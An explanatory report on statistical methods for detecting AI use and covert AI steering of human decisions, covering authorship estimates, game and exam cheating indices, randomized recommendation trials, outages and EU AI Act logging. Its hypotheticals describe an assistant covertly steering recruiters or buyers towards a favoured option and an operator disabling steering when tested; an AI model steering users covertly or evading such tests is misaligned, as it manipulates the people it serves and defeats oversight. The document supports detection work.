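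The single-word example also shows why a sound estimate for a group can't support a verdict on one author. Suppose 250 of 1,000 abstracts had AI help and all 250 contain "these". About a third of the other 750, or roughly 250, contain it too. The formula correctly gives 25%, but accusing everyone whose abstract contains the word would be wrong about half the time.

Adding abstracts makes the group estimate more precise but doesn't help classify any single abstract. With 100,000 abstracts, the estimate from this word has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. For a single abstract, the formula gives 100% if the word appears and −49% if it doesn't.

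Researchers sometimes use a method designed for groups of texts to label individual ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies the mixture method to each review or paper separately and labels it AI-aided if the estimated AI share exceeds 15%. Such labels can be reasonable for comparing thousands of reviews, where a few errors have limited effect, but they would be weak evidence for disciplining a reviewer.

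Detectors built for single texts use much more than one word, and their accuracy varies. Holzwarth and colleagues say that studies have repeatedly found them inaccurate, but the ones they cite date from 2023 and 2024. The peer-review detector described earlier has a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, but a conference that used it on 75,000 reviews could still falsely accuse up to 75 people of using AI.

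Group estimates also have a weakness, because they depend on a baseline for how people would write without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated collections and always came within 2 percentage points of the truth, but the simulation can't show whether people's vocabulary would have kept following the old trend. People may pick up words that AI uses often from reading them, or deliberately avoid them. If 40% of abstracts would now contain "these" without AI help, the estimated minimum share written with AI help falls from 25% to 17%. A mid-2025 survey offers some reassurance, as more than 70% of researchers said they used AI to help with writing.

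### Copied answers in examinations

Examiners were looking for undisclosed help long before AI could provide it. *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (Lewis and Thayer, 1998) explains that the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, uses the K-index to measure unusual agreement between two people's wrong answers. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared right answers, but the index can't detect copying from someone who made no mistakes.

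Another index, Wollack's omega, compares the total number of answers two test-takers share with the number predicted from the suspected copier's ability. The result is on the same scale as a z-score. Thompson's *Wollack Omega* gives a default threshold of 3.09, which about 1 honest pair in 1,000 would exceed.

That threshold is far too low for searching a whole examination. An examination with 500 candidates has 124,750 pairs, so about 125 honest pairs would exceed the threshold. To keep the chance of any false flag below 1%, an examiner can divide 1% by the number of pairs, a method called the Bonferroni correction. A pair then needs a score of about 5.2 to be flagged, close to FIDE's threshold for in-person chess. ETS has based its suggested K-index threshold on this correction since 1996.

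*Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams* (Nelson) describes a trial of a different index in two professional testing programmes. The results suggested that examiners should use the index only with great caution. Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, simulated a two-stage process much like FIDE's. They first looked for people with unusual answer patterns, then applied a copying index to them. The best combination caught more copying and controlled false positives better than the alternatives, but nobody yet knows whether it would do so with real candidates.

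Some outside evidence suggests that copying indices detect real copying. In the Colombian exams described earlier, measured copying was lower in rooms with stricter supervision. The officials' response, a supervised retake, suits the strength of the evidence because it gives honest students a chance to confirm their results.

AI creates a new problem for these indices. Two students who ask the same assistant may give the same wrong answers even if they have never met. Their high score would be good evidence that the answers had a common source, but an examiner would be wrong to conclude that one student had copied from the other.

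### Use, learning and steering

The cases differ in what they can detect as well as in how reliable they are.

| Case | Yardstick and baseline | Error rate | Independent confirmation | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go professionals since 2017 | Engine's best move; earlier professional games | No individual verdicts | Players without access to AI didn't improve | Learning |
| Confessed Go cheat | Engine's best move; her 51 other games | Roughly 1 game in 70 | Confession | Use |
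| Carlo Metta | Leela's top three moves; a few in-person games | 1 in 47 to 1 in 100,000, depending on the baseline | None; appeal succeeded | Nothing established |
| Bridge pairs | Success given the visible cards; innocent pairs | Developers aim for zero | Known cheats and human investigation | Use of hidden information |
| Biomedical papers | AI-associated words; trend from 2018 to 2022 | Within 2 percentage points in simulations | Surveys of researchers | Use across a group |
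| Exam candidates | Shared answers; answers expected at that ability | 1 pair in 1,000 at omega's default | Less copying under strict supervision | Use of another person's answers |

None of these methods shows that an AI pushed people towards an option it favoured. Studies of peer review come closest, because a review includes a decision, the score, as well as text. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites a study of ICLR 2024, a large AI conference, which found that at least 15.8% of reviews had AI help. These reviews tended to give higher scores, and the papers that received them were more likely to be accepted.

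The AI may have made reviewers more generous, but generous or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI, or the papers may have been better. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) rules out the last explanation by choosing 9,000 papers that each had one human-written and one AI-written review. A difference in scores within those pairs could still come from the kind of reviewer who uses AI. Separating that from the AI's influence would require knowing what score the same reviewer would have given alone.

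## Experiments and records that can confirm a flag

When a recruiter has had AI advice, nobody can see what they would have chosen without it. An experiment avoids this problem by randomizing the AI's recommendations. If the recruiter's choices then follow the random recommendations, the advice must be influencing them, because nothing else links the two.

### Letting a coin pick the recommendation

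Suppose a company suspects that its recruitment assistant is steering a recruiter. Colleagues who don't use the assistant pick 200 pairs of candidates they consider equally suitable. For each pair, a computer randomly chooses which candidate the assistant will recommend, and the recruiter then decides as usual.

A recruiter who ignores the assistant will agree with it about half the time, whatever their own tastes. Say they prefer the more experienced candidate in 90% of pairs. The assistant recommends that candidate in half the pairs, so the chance of agreement is

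0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

This baseline comes from the design of the experiment, so the analyst can't set it five points too low, as in the earlier example.

The expected number of agreements is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the recruiter agrees 124 times,

z = (124 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 3.4

Luck alone would produce 124 or more agreements in 200 pairs about once in 2,300 experiments. In the steering model, 62% agreement corresponds to an L (the share of decisions on which the recruiter follows the AI) of 0.24, with a 95% range of about 0.11 to 0.37. Detecting weaker influence takes more pairs. With an L of 0.10, the expected z-score is only 1.4 over 200 pairs and reaches 2.5 at 625 pairs.

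Even 124 agreements don't prove covert steering, because a recruiter may sensibly let the assistant break a tie between equally good candidates. The investigator also has to show that the assistant favoured one kind of candidate in ordinary use without good reason. Suppose its records show that it recommended one agency's candidates in 80% of such ties. A recruiter with an L of 0.24 who would otherwise choose those candidates half the time would choose them about 57% of the time.

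The employer should control the random choice if it can, because an operator who knows about the test could switch the steering off. This is easy if the assistant only displays a ranking, since the employer's software can swap the top two names before the recruiter sees them. A chatbot would need instructions to argue for the randomly chosen candidate. The test would then measure how persuasive the chatbot is on request, which may differ from what it does in normal use.

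Another way to vary the advice is to use two AI models that disagree. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier pension portfolios than GPT-4o did when given the same information. The researchers showed different people advice from different models and recorded each person's portfolio before and after the advice.

### Recording the first choice

If the recruiter has to choose before seeing the recommendation, the same 200 pairs can give much stronger evidence. Because the recommendation is random, about 100 first choices will match it. Suppose that after seeing it, the recruiter changes 30 decisions, 27 to the recommended candidate and 3 to the other. The final count is again 124 agreements (100 + 27 − 3). But if the advice had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and at least 27 of the 30 would favor the recommended candidate in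 only about one in 237,000 experiments.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 455 people and eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. People made a choice, saw the AI's message, and could then change their minds. In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the person hadn't chosen, so anyone who accepted the advice had to switch. People who had received advice on every earlier decision switched about 64% of the time. They knew they were getting advice, so this rate is a poor guide to how often covert steering would work.

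Asking people for a first choice may change their behaviour, because they can be reluctant to abandon a decision they have stated. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. Most decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and the rest served as advisers. Some of the deciders stated a preference and then discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, while a control group decided directly. Neither kind of advice changed what people gave. But the control group never stated a first preference, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of stating one. An employer could check for this by asking for first choices in a random half of cases.

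The record should also include options the AI advised against. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested an AI that told people which treatment plans to avoid. When it wrongly warned them off good plans, the share choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. An analyst who counted only agreement with positive recommendations would miss this influence.

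### Withholding advice

An employer that can't randomise the recommendations can withhold them at random instead. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports such an experiment in a real court, where a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail received an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessments didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. A steering investigation should instead compare how often people choose the favoured option with and without the advice, because advice can change many decisions without changing their overall accuracy.

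Withholding advice can also change how people respond to the advice they still get. Wolczynski and colleagues told a second group that the AI would advise them selectively, and the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen tasks. The table shows how often each group accepted advice in the last two decisions.

| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
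| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop in the second row could easily be due to chance, but the two kinds of user clearly responded differently. A trial that withholds advice therefore measures how much people rely on an assistant that sometimes doesn't answer, and an investigator shouldn't assume that people rely equally on one that always answers.

Withholding the assistant case by case also misses lasting persuasion, such as when the loan officer keeps rejecting restaurants with the assistant off. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise single decisions from those that randomise decision-makers or whole groups of them. Giving the assistant to some teams and not others can reveal lasting persuasion, provided the other teams have never used it. But this design needs more data. If ten teams make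 200 decisions each, and decisions within a team have a correlation of only 0.02, the 2,000 decisions provide about as much information as 400 independent ones.

Researchers can also pay people to stop using an AI, which doesn't require its operator's help. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a two-week experiment of this kind with 625 ChatGPT users. It measured social life, but the same method would work for testing whether an AI steers people's choices. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to the people who depend on it most.

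For a single person, the simplest check is a supervised retest on fresh cases without the assistant. Suppose a purchasing officer chose supplier A in 130 of 200 decisions with the assistant and in 100 of 200 in the retest. The difference has a z-score of about 3, compared with 4.2 if the investigator had known the 50% baseline for certain. The retest is weaker evidence than a randomised recommendation, because people may decide differently when watched. It will also understate the assistant's influence if the officer has learned the assistant's preferences.

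### Outages, updates and bans

Outsiders usually can't control what an AI recommends, but they can study what happens when it stops working. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study by Xiumin Martin and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to assess the tone of 19 years of company earnings calls. After ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to follow that tone almost immediately. During outages, the pattern almost disappeared. Like the chess test, the study measures agreement with a machine's judgement, but it uses the outages as the baseline.

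Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines 21 ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, small investors made 6.3% fewer trades and their trading volume fell by 5.6%, while measures of disagreement among investors rose. The fall in volume is only 2.3 standard errors from zero, despite more than 1.5 million observations. Observations from the same outage aren't independent, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

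Some investors may have switched to other AI tools during an outage, which would make ChatGPT's effect look smaller than it was. A bigger problem for anyone studying steering is that the people who still trade during an outage may differ from those who usually trade. If ChatGPT users wait for it to come back, a larger share of the remaining trades will come from people who never use it. The overall pattern would then change even if no one still trading chose differently. Separating these explanations would require records from individual accounts, which Xiaoxue He didn't have.

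A comparison group helps rule out other causes. *AIDA* (2026), a study based on a registry of AI outages, found that developers of cryptocurrency trading bots released less new code during outages, while their existing bots kept trading as usual. A general market disruption would probably have affected both. An employer could check whether an outage changed the decisions of staff who use the assistant but not those of colleagues who don't.

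Outages are more useful for studying groups than individuals. An employee who makes two close decisions an hour would make only 42 during 21 one-hour outages.

Bans last longer but give people time to find a way round them. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the share of searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by an estimated 52.2 percentage points on 3 April, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Productivity also recovered quickly. Many people probably kept using ChatGPT, so comparing choices before and after the ban would understate its influence.

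A model update is more promising, because people keep using the assistant and only its advice changes. Suppose an update makes a bank's assistant favour cautious pensions instead of risky ones. Advisers choose a risky pension in 55% of 400 decisions before the update and 45% of 400 afterwards, a difference with a z-score of 2.8. But falling markets could have made everyone more cautious. If colleagues without the assistant also chose risky pensions 3 points less often, the update can explain only 7 of the 10 points. With 400 decisions by those colleagues in each period, the z-score falls to 1.4, because the effect is smaller and the colleagues' choices add random error.

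### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the operator's instructions | Whether the person asked for a recommendation, and whether someone told the assistant to favour an option | AI operator, or the employer if it set up the assistant |
| Advice as displayed, including order and warnings | Which option the assistant favoured in each case | AI operator or employer |
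| Timestamps and model versions | Whether the advice came before the choice, and when the assistant changed | AI operator |
| First choice, edits and final decision | Whether the person moved towards the favoured option | Employer |

An investigator usually needs records from both the operator and the employer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical system logs aren't enough, because many failures come from how people delegate work to an AI and oversee it. This is true of steering, since a log of the AI's output can't show whether the recruiter had already decided.

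Keeping all these records seriously threatens privacy. Prompts may contain a patient's symptoms or a job applicant's history, and a full record of edits would let managers watch how their staff think. The statistical test requires only a case number, the option the AI recommended, the first and final choices, the times and the model version, not the text of conversations. An employer could store these data separately and let an independent examiner open the full conversations only after a flag. The examiner would need the text to see how the assistant had steered people.

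### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act doesn't yet require most of these records. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but those for high-risk systems come later. One of these later rules, Article 12, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

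The high-risk list includes tools for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, but an ordinary purchasing assistant would probably fall outside it. Even where Article 12 applies, the logs may not contain what the investigator needs. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specifically require a record of what a person chose before seeing the advice.

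Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. In that time, a loan officer with ten borderline applications a week decides about 260 of them. By the earlier calculations, that is almost enough for an expected z-score of 5 if L is 0.30, but only about a tenth of the number required if L is 0.10. Employers that want to detect light steering should therefore keep the short statistical record for longer than six months.

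Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duty to disclose AI interactions took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems that generate content had until 2 December to comply with a separate rule on marking it as AI-generated. Neither duty would expose the steering in the purchasing example, because the officer already knows that the assistant is an AI but doesn't know which supplier it favours.

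The EU's AI Office can help investigators get records that an employer can't obtain. It can order operators to explain their systems, give access to them and keep relevant data. These powers cover systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. The office can act after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation.

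### From flag to finding

The AI Office's procedure is also a useful model for employers. Before ruling against an operator, the office must send it preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The operator can defend itself and see the case file, except for confidential material. An employer should follow this example instead of presuming guilt from a score, as FIDE does, or keeping part of the method secret, as Kramnik did. It could proceed as follows:

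1. Before looking at the results, write down the favoured option, the decisions to count, the baseline and the threshold.
2. After a flag, preserve the records immediately. Tell the staff concerned that the inquiry is about the assistant and that nobody has accused them of misconduct.
3. Ask an independent analyst to repeat the test with the highest plausible baseline. If the score then looks ordinary, close the case.
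4. Run an experiment on new decisions, with random recommendations if possible. The decisions that raised the flag can't also confirm it.
5. Use the records to check whether the assistant favoured the option without good reason, and whether the cause was the model, its instructions or the documents it used.
6. Give the operator and the affected staff the method, the relevant data and the preliminary conclusions, with enough time to reply and consult their own expert.
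7. Let someone who didn't run the tests make the finding and give written reasons, including when the evidence clears the assistant.

The employer can switch the assistant off before there is a finding. If a triage tool might be delaying urgent care, even a weak flag could justify pausing it, as long as nurses can work safely without it. Punishing a person, such as an adviser who knowingly hid AI use from clients, requires much stronger evidence.

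A finding against the recruitment assistant wouldn't show which decisions it had changed, so the company would have to offer a fresh review to every candidate who lost a close decision while the recruiter was using the assistant.
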